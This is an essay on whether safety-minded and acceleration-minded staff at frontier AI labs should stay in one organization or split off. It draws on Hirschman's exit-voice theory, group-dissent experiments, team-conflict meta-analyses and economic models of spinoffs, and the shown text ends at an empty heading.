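# Safety and Acceleration Factions in AI Labs: Keeping Them in One Organization or Splitting

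## One organization or two: the question and the two positions

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's xAI is another. Training such a model takes enormous computing power ("compute"), so a lab needs investors and paying customers, and both want better models soon. The labs also employ people who think AI could cause a catastrophe, and their concerns conflict with the pressure to move quickly. This conflict has already led a group to leave OpenAI and found Anthropic, which started in 2021 and now competes with OpenAI. People in the field still disagree about whether that was a good outcome. A lab might hold together better, and build safer AI, if it keeps its safety and acceleration camps inside and lets them argue. Or it might do better on one of those counts if one camp leaves to start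 its own company.

### The two factions

The safety faction in a lab would accept delay or lost revenue to reduce the risks of AI. Many of its members work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and others work on testing, security or policy. The acceleration faction gives priority to faster research and release. Some of its members have commercial reasons. Others want the benefits of AI to arrive sooner, or believe that moving fast is safer because a careful company that falls behind has little influence over how others build AI.

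Because of that last argument, many people belong partly to both camps. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic and becoming its chief executive, is a clear example. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* describes his appearance on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast, where he recalled urging OpenAI's leaders to believe in scaling, the observation that models improve greatly when developers make them bigger and train them on more data. He also recalled thinking that the safety implications would be enormous. In June 2026 he told the journalist Emily Chang, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that he put the chance of civilizational collapse at 10 to 25 percent and that Anthropic was planning for its compute to grow tenfold a year.

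In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, writes that dozens of people there work on making models more capable because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. He says they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin thinks they are wrong about the benefit, and he offers no survey to support the number. If his description is correct, the safety and acceleration factions are harder to separate cleanly, because these people's willingness to speed up AI depends on who runs the company. A new lab with a reputation for caution could then draw people into capabilities work who would otherwise have stayed out of it.

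### Exit, voice and loyalty

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from economics. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to a firm, organization or country that has gone wrong. Exit means leaving without trying to fix things, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns. Voice means staying and objecting to bring about change. Loyalty is the attachment that makes a dissatisfied member more likely to stay and object when leaving would be easier.

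Hirschman's best-known claim is that exit can weaken voice. Economists usually expect a firm that loses customers to notice the lost revenue and improve, but Hirschman pointed to cases where this failed, among them the Nigerian railways. The shippers who cared most about good service moved their goods to trucks. The state-backed railway could absorb the loss, and it no longer had to deal with the customers most likely to complain. Their departure, in Hirschman's phrase, "fatally weakened" voice.

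Other employers would often gladly hire a researcher who objects loudly to a hasty release, and a lab with plenty of investors can replace those who leave without changing its plans. After several such departures, the remaining staff favour speed more on average, although nobody has changed their mind. Writers on group behaviour call this evaporative cooling, by analogy with a liquid that cools as its most energetic molecules escape.

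The effect may not always run that way. A complaint carries more weight from someone who could plausibly leave and take a team along than from someone with nowhere to go. People who cannot leave also have a reason to organize and press their leaders, since they have no other option. Voice may be weakest between these extremes, when only the most mobile members can leave. AI labs are probably close to this middle case, because a well-known researcher can raise money for a new company within months, while a junior tester cannot.

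Hirschman also saw a less flattering side to loyalty. Writing about emigrants to the United States, he argued that people who have given up a great deal to enter a new country feel compelled to like it, and so put off admitting any doubts. When they can no longer suppress those doubts, they may express them with unusual force. He was not writing about companies, but people who gave up senior posts to found a safer lab have made a similar sacrifice, and would probably be slow to find fault with the lab.

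### The case for staying together

An employee may learn of a planned training run or release early enough to object while managers can still change it, whereas an outside critic generally learns of it from the announcement. Safety staff can also examine unreleased models and run experiments on more compute than a university or charity could afford. If they stay, they avoid creating another competitor. Amodei says in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that building such expensive models requires a company with a business model. A breakaway lab therefore has to compete for customers with the firm its founders left.

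In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines an AI developer in a hurry, with little interest in misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and ten employees who take the danger seriously. He argues that they should stay because "Ten is much better than zero." They have almost no political capital, so the company will reverse any measure that is expensive, uses much compute or demands much of colleagues. Within those limits, they can gather evidence of risk, install safeguards and do alignment research. Shlegeris also wants people outside the company to produce research that the ten can use.

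Other safety researchers disputed the practical side of this. Shlegeris had supposed that ten people among a thousand researchers, or 1 percent of the staff, might get about 3 percent of the compute. One sceptic thought 0.3 percent was more likely, because a company gives its chips to the work it values most, though he thought useful safety work was still possible with that amount. His larger objection was that almost every useful safeguard disrupts other people's work. A company can also separate its teams so that the ten never see the riskiest projects, or decide that people with such worries cause problems and stop hiring them.

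Inside information may also be worth less than it seems. In *How useful is the information you get*, a later post that a colleague named Anders helped write, Shlegeris's median guess was that working at a frontier lab tells a person about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future would. This is one informed outsider's estimate, and it covers only information. It does not address the argument about access to models and compute, which researchers need for experiments and cannot get just by waiting.

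A more hopeful version of the case holds that the two factions can trade with each other. A safety researcher who defended working at a lab made this argument in an online exchange with critics. He argued that capabilities teams are less short of raw resources than of serial time, the time taken by steps that have to follow one another. If a lab with a twelve-month schedule gives 5 percent of its compute to alignment work, it runs somewhat fewer experiments, many of which would have run side by side anyway. If a safety review adds 5 percent to the schedule, every later step slips by two and a half weeks, and the capabilities teams resent it far more. So the safety faction can ask for compute, salaries and a team of its own, and get much of what it values while the capabilities teams give up little that matters to them. The company also gets some good publicity from the research, which the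 researcher thought harmless as long as the research was good. But he said that anyone who takes such a job needs firm convictions and must be able to disagree with the company without inventing excuses for it.

A critic replied that if safety staff never slow a release, the company is simply buying a "safety-coated PR shield" for a modest sum. The critic added that safety teams have run into trouble when they asked for enough to affect the schedule, citing a team that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute and later dissolved. The researcher conceded that this episode reflected badly on OpenAI but maintained that a bargain can leave both sides better off without delaying anything.

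The two were partly talking about different dangers. Trades of this kind suit problems that more research can solve while the company's other work continues. They don't help when the research shows that the company should not release a model. Someone then has to ask colleagues to stop, and a safety team that has avoided conflict by never asking doesn't know whether they would.

Staying may also change the safety researchers who stay. Some lab employees complain that safety researchers in these companies drift toward work that helps the product, avoid asking how methods that work today might fail in more powerful systems, and come to overrate what insiders know. One of them readily admitted that outsiders have blind spots too. But if the drift is real, a lab could keep its whole safety faction and still lose most of its dissent.

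### The case for splitting

Amodei has made the best-known argument for leaving, which is based on distrust of an organization's leaders. In the June 2026 interview, he says that Anthropic faces hard safety questions every day and that people there disagree with him and with each other, but that disagreement "alone is not sufficient to leave". If an employee comes to believe that the leaders are dishonest, or that their stated values are not their real ones, he says it becomes very hard to go on working with them. This makes sense because employees who stay have to rely on persuasion, and persuading a leader to adopt a policy achieves little if nobody can trust that leader to carry it out.

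On Kamath's podcast, according to NDTV, he offered a general rule: "Don't argue with someone else's vision." People with a strong idea and a few allies, he said, should go their own way, where they are responsible only for their own mistakes. In the June interview he said that the market and public opinion will judge between the two companies, and that he was at peace with this.

This is a founder's account of a rival, so it gives one side of a quarrel. It also makes two separate arguments. The argument about trust explains why a person might reasonably give up on voice. At least one researcher who later left OpenAI has made the same distinction, naming untrustworthy leadership as a significant reason for leaving and poor safety policies as an insignificant one. The advice not to argue with another person's vision is much broader, and would justify leaving an honest employer over a difference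 of taste. It resembles the American preference Hirschman described for "the neatness of exit over the messiness and heartbreak of voice".

It also fits AI less well than it fits most businesses. A person who leaves a restaurant to open a better one escapes the bad cooking, but someone who leaves a lab because its models might cause a catastrophe is still exposed to those models. Hirschman distinguished private goods, which a person can leave entirely, from public goods and harms, which still affect people who leave. Answering only for one's own mistakes helps little if another firm's mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Market success also does not directly measure safety. Amodei says that business customers care about trust, but he also calls model quality the most important thing in the competition for them, and an accident that has not yet happened does not show up in anyone's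 sales.

Amodei answers that a rival can influence the company its founders left. He describes a "race to the top" in which firms copy one another's good practice, partly out of admiration and partly for fear of looking bad. As an example of admiration, he says Google DeepMind took up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, after Anthropic did. Hirschman had noticed something similar in the hippies of the 1960s, whose conspicuous withdrawal from ordinary society seemed to him closer to voice than the quiet departures of earlier pioneers. Founding a competitor removes the objectors from one lab and adds another entrant to the race, but if Amodei is right, it also lets them continue the argument from a stronger position.

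### Stability and safety are different outcomes

Stability means an organization keeps its people and leadership and can still make decisions. Safety outcomes are what it does about risk: the tests it runs, the releases it delays, the resources it gives to safety work, and the way it handles incidents. People often judge safety outcomes by stability, which is a poor indicator of them.

In February 2026 two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within two days of each other. Tech Brew (2026) reported that half of the founding team had then gone. It noted that turnover is normal at large technology firms, but took the cluster of departures from AI companies that winter as evidence of a deeper ethical problem. For xAI, at least, that is hard to establish from the departures alone, because Wu and Ba posted friendly farewells and Musk gave the impression that he had pushed them out. The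 loss of half its founders is good evidence that a company is unstable, but almost no evidence of whether it tests its models properly.

It is just as easy to mistake harmony for safety. A lab whose safety faction has stopped objecting will look harmonious and lose few people, yet it may be the most dangerous kind. A lab that fights bitterly over a release and then postpones it is less stable that year, but it has done more for safety. Splits are harder still to judge, because a departure can leave both companies calmer, each full of people who agree, whether their combined work on risk increases, decreases or stays the same.

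### What the record leaves out

Disagreements that are resolved quietly rarely become public. If a safety researcher persuades a manager to delay a model for a month, neither has much reason to publicize it, whereas a mass resignation makes the news. Public evidence therefore probably makes shared organizations look more quarrelsome and less effective than they are. It also leaves out objections that managers dismissed without anyone resigning. Legal agreements can also keep employees from speaking publicly. Oliver Habryka, in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, says he is confident that Anthropic, like OpenAI, asked at least some employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company and to keep those agreements secret. He relies on private information that he says he cannot share.

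The motives are unclear even for public departures. In a discussion among people who follow the labs closely, one could think of only one or two safety researchers who had quit a leading lab in protest at its safety policies. Another counted about six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Others said that most leavers they knew had left because they found the lab unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere.

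The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if Amodei and his colleagues had stayed. They might have slowed its releases, or they might equally have lost the argument and contributed their talent and reputation to a company that moved just as fast. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic does not settle the question, because the departure both removed a particular group of people from OpenAI and gave it a competitor.

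## What experiments show about dissent in groups

Psychologists can give the same decision to many small groups, create disagreement within some of them, and compare the results, which observers of OpenAI cannot do. In these experiments, disagreement often improves the decision. But in studies of real teams, those that report more conflict tend to perform somewhat worse.

### Hidden profiles

A group can hold all the evidence it needs and still choose badly, because each member has only part of it. Psychologists call this a hidden profile when the facts that everyone knows favour one option but facts scattered among the members favour a better one. A lab preparing a release could be in this position if a tester knows of a worrying result, an engineer knows of a weak safeguard, and neither fact looks decisive alone. In a 1985 study by Garold Stasser and William Titus, 83 percent of groups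 chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 percent did when members held different pieces.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement helps groups make better decisions. Students acted as a committee choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. On the full evidence, Candidate C was clearly best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet listed all four of each rival's good points and only two of the bad ones, while listing three good and three bad points for C. The students studied their sheets, wrote down a favourite and handed the sheets back. The experimenters then used those favourites to form three-person groups, some in agreement and some not. Each group had to choose a candidate unanimously.

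Of the 28 groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate at first, 2 chose C, the correct candidate (7 percent). Of the 46 groups that disagreed but had nobody in favour of C, 12 chose C (26 percent). Of the 42 divided groups in which one member favoured C from the start, 26 chose C (62 percent). All 19 groups that had the full information chose C.

So a dissenter seems to help even when mistaken, although this is the least certain of the results. If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had found C, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual test. The benefit of having someone who is right was much clearer.

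Disagreement may have helped because it led groups to talk longer and share more facts. In the videotaped discussions, divided groups talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71 percent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. Four of the agreeing groups never mentioned any facts about C. In one, the members compared favourites, saw that they matched and stopped. The amount of disagreement made no difference to the result, as groups with one dissenter against two did as well as groups split three ways.

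An older result is less promising for a lab with two camps. Stasser and Titus also set up four-person groups in which two members were meant to favour one wrong option and the other two a different wrong option. Only 12 percent of these groups found the right answer, compared with 24 percent of groups whose members were meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the set-up largely failed, since the members' actual preferences matched the plan in at most 15 of 57 groups. They also acknowledge that two solid factions may influence each other differently from the way a lone dissenter influences a group, and their own experiment did not include groups split into two such factions.

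### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

If even a mistaken dissenter helps, a company might get the same benefit without the quarrels by assigning someone to object. The Catholic Church did this for centuries with the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood. If appointed critics were effective, a lab would lose little if its real critics left in a split.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, had doubted for years that appointing a devil's advocate worked. She describes two tests of it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low award and saw that two others agreed. In some groups, the fourth member argued for a high award. The experimenters had written all the messages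 in advance, so the only difference was whether participants thought the dissenter was sincere or had been told to disagree. Participants who thought the dissenter was sincere produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same scripted comments in every condition. The group either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew it was the opposite of the assigned one, or knew it was the same. Only the sincere dissenter led participants to suggest more and better solutions. An advocate who had been told to make the argument did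 not produce this benefit, even when the group knew the advocate believed it. Nemeth suggests that playing a role shows no courage or conviction, and that people respond differently to someone they cannot hope to persuade.

She reports which condition did best but not by how much, and both experiments measured thoughts and ideas, which may not lead to a correct decision. Other researchers have had better results with assigned critics. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects...*, note that in earlier studies, groups with a devil's advocate outperformed groups that relied on expert advice without conflict. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes three-person groups that repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. The groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice when their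 members had disagreed beforehand and one of them also played devil's advocate.

So an assigned critic is probably better than none, but a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees. Labs also employ red teams, whose job is to make a model misbehave. Their work depends less on sincerity because colleagues can check the failures they demonstrate. Red teams help less when the disagreement is about how much risk to accept.

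### Conflict in working teams

Most of these experiments put strangers together for an hour or two. To study lasting teams, researchers usually ask members how much they disagree and compare the answers with a measure of the team's performance. They distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. Later researchers added process conflict, over who does what and how, and status conflict, over rank and influence. For years, management textbooks taught that task conflict was largely useful and relationship conflict harmful.

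De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, checked that advice with a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. They found that task conflict and relationship conflict correlated with worse performance to almost the same degree. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, pooled studies of 8,880 groups and found no link between task conflict and performance. Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, have since analysed more than twice as many samples and found a small negative link. The table gives the average correlation of each kind of conflict with team performance.

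| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Task | Relationship | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 studies | −.23 | −.22 | – | – |
| de Wit and colleagues | 116 studies | −.01 | −.16 | −.15 | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 samples | −.09 | −.28 | −.33 | −.38 |

Correlations run from −1 to 1, and zero means no straight-line relationship. A correlation of −.09 is very weak and would account for less than 1 percent of the variation in performance between teams. The correlation also varies widely around this average. Yuan and colleagues estimate that in 80 percent of settings the true correlation for task conflict lies between −.48 and .30, so in some teams, arguing about the work goes with clearly better results.

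De Wit and colleagues found that task conflict was more positively related to performance in top management teams than in other teams, and in studies that measured decision quality or financial results. The correlation was .09 for top management teams, though the margin of error just included zero, and −.21 for other teams. This would be encouraging for a lab whose executives disagree, but Yuan and colleagues, who had more data, found no noticeable difference for top management teams. They also found that task conflict did not significantly improve performance on any measure, and that its relationship with performance was more negative in larger teams.

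These correlations do not show that arguments make teams fail, because a team that is missing its targets has more to argue about. De Dreu and Weingart suspect that this effect is strong enough to outweigh any benefit of conflict in the figures. The measures of performance also suit the present question poorly. They are usually output, profit, grades or a rating of the team, and a team that argued for three months and then postponed a dangerous release would score badly on most of them.

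The evidence on stability is easier to interpret. In the 2003 data, members' satisfaction correlated at −.32 with task conflict and −.54 with relationship conflict, and dissatisfied people are more likely to leave. De Wit and colleagues also found considerably less trust in teams with more task conflict (a correlation of −.45). Disagreement can therefore make an organization harder to hold together even when it doesn't harm the decision.

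### When an argument about work turns personal

Task and relationship conflict usually occur together, with an average correlation of .54 in De Dreu and Weingart's data. Task conflict did more damage to performance when the two were closely linked. Its correlation with performance was −.35 where the link was strong, compared with only −.10 where it was weak. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger set of studies.

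Whether disagreement about work becomes personal seems to depend largely on trust. Tony Simons and Randall Peterson found that such disagreement went along with personal friction mainly in teams whose members distrusted one another. People who doubt a colleague's motives may hear an objection as an attack or a bid for power. If they respond to it that way, the next objection is personal from the start. Hostility also seems to impair thinking. In an experiment by Peter Carnevale and Tahira Probst, people who expected a hostile negotiation became less flexible and creative, while those who expected a cooperative one did not.

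Some disputes in a lab are more likely to turn personal than others. Arguing about whether a test result is alarming is task conflict, but arguing about who gets the compute, or who may halt a release, is closer to process and status conflict, which have the worst record in the table. This is a problem for the bargain in which a safety team accepts compute and staff in return for leaving the schedule alone. The bargain avoids a quarrel over the schedule, but it makes the division of resources the main thing the two sides have to negotiate.

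Amodei's account of leaving OpenAI over distrust fits these findings, but the research cannot show whether distrust made the disagreements there bitter or resulted from them.

### Faultlines

Trust is harder to maintain when several differences divide people along the same line, which researchers call a faultline. They developed the idea by studying traits such as age and gender. A lab would have a strong faultline if its safety researchers also worked on a separate floor, had trained in the same few places and socialized together, so that colleagues could guess someone's opinion of a release from where they sat.

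*Demographic Faultlines* (Thatcher and Patel, 2011) pooled the early research, but it has been retracted and its results are not safe to use. *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) covers 168 studies and 24,953 teams, but it shares two authors with the retracted paper, which is a reason for some caution. It separates dormant faultlines, where members differ but do not think of themselves as divided, from activated ones, where they do. Dormant faultlines were associated with more conflict but had no direct link to performance or satisfaction, and their harmful effects depended on activation.

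If the finding extends to beliefs about AI, a lab can employ two distinct groups without much trouble until something makes people take sides. A disputed firing could do that, or a release that one group learns about late.

### Why people keep objections to themselves

Dissent cannot improve a decision if nobody voices it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of decision-making groups often kept differing views to themselves because they feared how others would judge them or felt pressure to conform. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study, and 85 percent recalled at least one time they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of getting a bad reputation.

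Even people with permission to criticise may find it unpleasant. Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* describes a 2014 study in which people whom researchers had assigned to give negative feedback felt that their own sense of belonging was threatened. Employees who object unasked can't say they were told to, and they may also be risking their jobs. If colleagues see a critic lose their job, others may stop speaking up, which is the chilling effect that critics alleged at OpenAI in October 2026.

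Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenger, even a mistaken one, frees other people to think differently. When an outspoken researcher leaves a lab, colleagues with milder doubts may therefore stop voicing them. Evaporative cooling would then reduce open dissent by more than the loss of the people who left.

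Leaders can make objections more likely. Earlier hidden-profile studies found that groups with a norm of critical discussion made better decisions, and that when the leader's own information pointed to the wrong option, leaders who invited contributions did better than those who gave directions. De Dreu and West (2001) found in *Minority dissent and team innovation* that work teams with more minority dissent produced more innovations, but only where members had a large part in decisions. A safety researcher who can comment on a release plan but has no part in deciding it lacks the role that made dissent useful in those teams.

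### Separate units under one leadership

Some companies try to get the advantages of a split without anyone leaving. In *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004), Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman compared 35 attempts by established businesses to launch breakthrough products. More than 90 percent of the projects succeeded when they had a separate unit, with its own staff and culture, under the same senior executives as the main business. Only a quarter of the projects run inside existing departments succeeded, and none succeeded when run by cross-functional teams or by teams without management support.

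A lab could organize its safety work this way, with a separate budget and a head who reports directly to the chief executive. That would shield the team from daily pressure to help with the product and give both factions a superior with authority to settle their disputes. But O'Reilly and Tushman were studying new products, which benefit from being left alone by the main business, while a safety team has to interfere with the main business to do its job. If separation also keeps the team away from unreleased models, the lab has created a hidden profile, because the people who know most about the risks are cut off from the people who make the decisions.

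### From three students to an AI lab

Choosing a pilot in the experiment was much easier than deciding whether to release a model. The students knew that one candidate was best and that they could identify that candidate by pooling their information. Nobody can look up whether a model is safe enough, and a release that causes no accident may simply have been lucky. The students also wanted the same thing, since each member of a successful group entered a draw for a music voucher. In a lab, a delay may cost one person a bonus and relieve another. Toma and Butera, in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, point out that real group members often have competitive incentives, which give them reasons to withhold information. Economists include such conflicts of interest in their formal models of disagreement, whereas the classic experiments mostly remove them.

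The experiment also gave each dissenter a veto, because the three students had to choose unanimously. A chief executive can overrule a safety team, so the success rates among divided groups probably overstate what an objector without a veto could achieve. Opponents in an AI lab also have to keep working together, which gives personal friction time to build up. And no experimenter let dissenters leave and start a competing group, so no experiment compares one divided group with two groups that each agree internally.

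Dissent should help a lab most with questions of fact that its staff can still investigate, such as whether a safeguard works or how a model behaved in testing. The objector may have information that others lack, and even a mistaken objection can prompt a proper search. For dissent to help, the objector needs to believe the objection, have a real part in the decision, and speak early enough for managers to change the plan. Colleagues also have to trust the objector's motives, and the objector has to be able to speak without risking their career.

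Dissent is likely to help less when the factions agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, or about whether the company should be racing at all. More discussion may clarify that disagreement without helping to resolve it. Each time the question comes up again, the argument reduces trust and satisfaction within the lab, and it is much less likely to lead to a better decision.

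## Economic models of disagreement: when to stay and when to leave

The experiments on dissent mostly involved people who wanted the same thing and could not leave. Economists have modelled people who have their own interests and can leave. They specify what each person knows, wants and can choose, then work out what each will do. Such a model cannot explain what happened at OpenAI, but it shows which conditions an argument for staying or splitting depends on.

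### A leader who needs convinced staff

*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an organization of two people. A decision maker has information about which project is likely to succeed and chooses one. An implementer, who may not have that information, carries it out. Each has a favourite project regardless of the evidence, and dissent means their favourites differ.

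If the decision maker and the implementer prefer the same project, she can choose it against the evidence and still count on his willing work. If he prefers the other project, he works hard on her favourite only when it looks likely to succeed, so she has to take the evidence more seriously. His dissent also makes her choices more credible, because he knows that she would lose his effort by choosing badly. The drawback is that he is less motivated whenever she chooses the project he dislikes.

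An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A chief executive values a successful early release at 10 and a successful late one at 6. Tests favour early and late release equally often, and the option they favour is right 60 percent of the time. Staff effort equals the chance that the chosen option is right if staff prefer that option, and 0.6 times that chance if they do not. The release succeeds if the option is right and the effort pays off, so the chance of success is the chance that the option is right multiplied by staff effort. The table shows which option the chief executive chooses and how often it succeeds.

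| | Staff who also prefer early release | Staff who prefer late release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests favour early release | Early, 36% | Early, 22% |
| Tests favour late release | Early, 16% | Late, 36% |
| Average success | 26% | 29% |

Dissent is slightly better here because it changes her decision in the second row. If she instead valued a late release at only 2, she would release early whatever the tests showed, her reluctant staff would work half-heartedly, and the average success rate would fall to about 16 percent. When a leader will not change her mind, dissent only makes success less likely.

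In this model, the safety faction has influence because it does work the leader needs. Researchers who train an AI model to follow instructions have some influence, since the product depends on them. A separate safety unit has much less if no release depends on its work. This is another weakness of separate units, the arrangement that suits new products.

*Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) provides some evidence from ordinary companies. It counts a top executive as independent if he or she joined before the current chief executive took over. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives tended to be less profitable. This is a correlation, and it concerns profit rather than safety. The measure also doesn't work for a lab whose founder still runs it, because no executive there joined before the founder took charge.

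Banks have an arrangement closer to a safety veto. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar model a trading floor where a trader selects an asset and a risk manager approves or refuses it, and they ask when this design fails. Reluctant implementers can only make a bad decision harder to carry out, but a risk manager can stop it if the bank's leaders respect the refusal.

### Two advocates or one investigator

A leader can also use disagreement to find evidence. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) model a decision maker who has no evidence and must pay others to look for it. Those she pays may find evidence for one course of action, for the opposite, for both or for neither. She wants to act when the evidence points only one way and to keep the status quo when it conflicts or there is none. She cannot see how hard anyone searches, and she can base pay only on her final decision.

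A single neutral investigator has little reason to look for evidence on both sides. If the decision-maker pays him when she acts, he loses his reward by finding evidence on both sides, because she then keeps the status quo. If she pays him when she keeps the status quo, he can earn the money by doing nothing. Two advocates, each paid when the decision goes his way, both have a reason to search.

Let x be the chance that a search on one side finds something, and K the cost of that search. An investigator who searches one side gets paid with probability x. If he searches both sides, he gets paid only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The second search adds x(1 − 2x) to his chance of payment, and adds nothing once x reaches one half. An advocate's search adds x(1 − x) to his chance of winning. If x is 0.3, getting both searches done costs the decision maker an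 average of 3.5K with one investigator and 2K with two advocates.

In *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, agents who already favour one side also cost less to hire than impartial ones. This helps a lab with sincere factions, because people who care about the answer will do some of the searching anyway.

But advocates have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side, and this is tolerable only if their opponents can find that evidence. A small safety team cannot check a capabilities team that has most of the compute and controls access to the model. Paying safety researchers in company shares can also weaken their incentive to argue for caution, since they gain when a profitable release goes ahead. Finally, the theory assumes a decision maker who wants the right answer, but the head of a lab may belong to one of the factions.

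### What agreement is worth

*Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010) describes what a firm gains and loses when its people share beliefs and values. Managers delegate more and monitor less because they expect employees to choose as they would themselves. Employees are more satisfied and work harder. They also coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less time trying to influence one another. But the firm experiments less and collects less information, because people who all expect the same answer see little point in running a test and have no sceptical colleague to convince.

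Van den Steen studied mergers, where two firms that each agree internally have to work together. A split is roughly a merger in reverse. If the theory carries over, both the old lab and the new one should become more stable and faster, but less curious. Both would then get worse at finding out what could go wrong, which is an important part of safety.

The effects of agreement depend largely on what the members agree about. A lab whose staff all think AI is dangerous may test its models more thoroughly than a divided lab would. But it is less likely to question the beliefs that brought its founders together, such as the belief that the world is safer with their company at the frontier.

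### When disagreement is worth a new company

Economists call a company a spinoff if its founders left another firm in the same industry to start it, whether or not that firm approved. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, model a team of managers trying to find the best strategy for their firm. Each manager receives imperfect evidence about the best strategy over time and honestly shares an opinion with the others. The firm then adopts an average of the managers' opinions, weighted by their influence.

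A firm loses value in proportion to the square of the distance between its strategy and the best one. A manager who disagrees with the strategy can therefore estimate this loss, and leaves once the estimate reaches the cost of starting a new firm.

Suppose that strategies run from 0, the fastest, to 10, the most cautious. One manager believes 7 is right, and all her colleagues believe 3 is. She measures the loss from the firm's choice as the square of its distance from 7. If she has no influence, the firm chooses 3 and the loss is 16. If she has a quarter of the influence, the firm chooses 4 and the loss is 9. If she has half, the firm chooses 5 and the loss is 4. So if starting a new firm costs 10, she leaves when she has no influence and stays when she has a quarter of it, even though nobody has changed their mind.

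Klepper and Thompson had trouble explaining why the managers disagree at all. They write in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005) that "disagreements are not possible among rational actors that talk to each other." Two equally well-informed colleagues who learn that they have reached different conclusions should each move towards the other's view until they agree. Klepper and Thompson therefore assume that one manager has better information than the others, who cannot tell that she does. They keep treating her opinion as one among many, while she gives her own evidence more weight.

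This assumption could equally describe a lab whose safety researchers had better judgment than their bosses or one whose fastest builders did. It also makes the person who leaves the better judge by definition, and Klepper and Thompson acknowledge that the superior performance of spinoffs is "virtually built into the model".

### Evidence from cars, chips and lasers

The theory grew out of real cases such as Olds Motor Works. The company made the first great American car, but to pay for it, Ransom Olds had given up control to a wealthy investor, Samuel Smith. Olds clashed with Smith and Smith's son over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects. The Smiths forced him out in 1904, and he founded Reo. Two years later, the head of sales and the chief engineer also left after the Smiths withdrew support for the pair's new four-cylinder car at the last minute. General Motors bought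 the weakened Olds Motor Works in 1908.

Fairchild Semiconductor began in 1957, when eight leading employees left their firm after a disagreement. It became one of the two leaders of its industry and then produced 24 spinoffs. Two groups left in 1961 because Gordon Moore, its head of research, had not seen the full potential of integrated circuits. Moore left with Robert Noyce in 1968 to found Intel, frustrated by the parent company and by Fairchild's failure to turn research into products.

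In many innovative industries, more than a fifth of new firms are spinoffs, and they outperform other start-ups. More successful firms produce more spinoffs, and those spinoffs tend to do better. Departures are also more common around takeovers, and in the semiconductor industry they were more common at firms that had hired a chief executive from outside. Klepper and Thompson attribute this to existing managers losing influence when someone new takes charge. *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit* (Klepper, 2007) tested the theory on every company that entered the American car industry from 1895 to 1966.

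So losing a talented group does not prove that a firm was weak. Olds and Fairchild were leaders before they declined, although most of their spinoffs appeared after the decline had begun. In the model, the parent's performance also falls as disagreement grows, because some of its managers must have been following misleading evidence.

The case histories cover prominent spinoffs, so they mostly leave out dissidents whose ideas were bad and whose companies soon closed. They also rely partly on the founders' own testimony. A founder is more likely to remember leaving over an idea than over stock options, though pay did play a part at National Semiconductor and a few others.

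People may also leave because they do not want to change. Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, describe spinoffs whose founders wanted to continue something their old firm was giving up. A safety faction that thinks a lab has abandoned its original caution is more like these founders than like an inventor whose design was rejected.

### The steps to a breakaway

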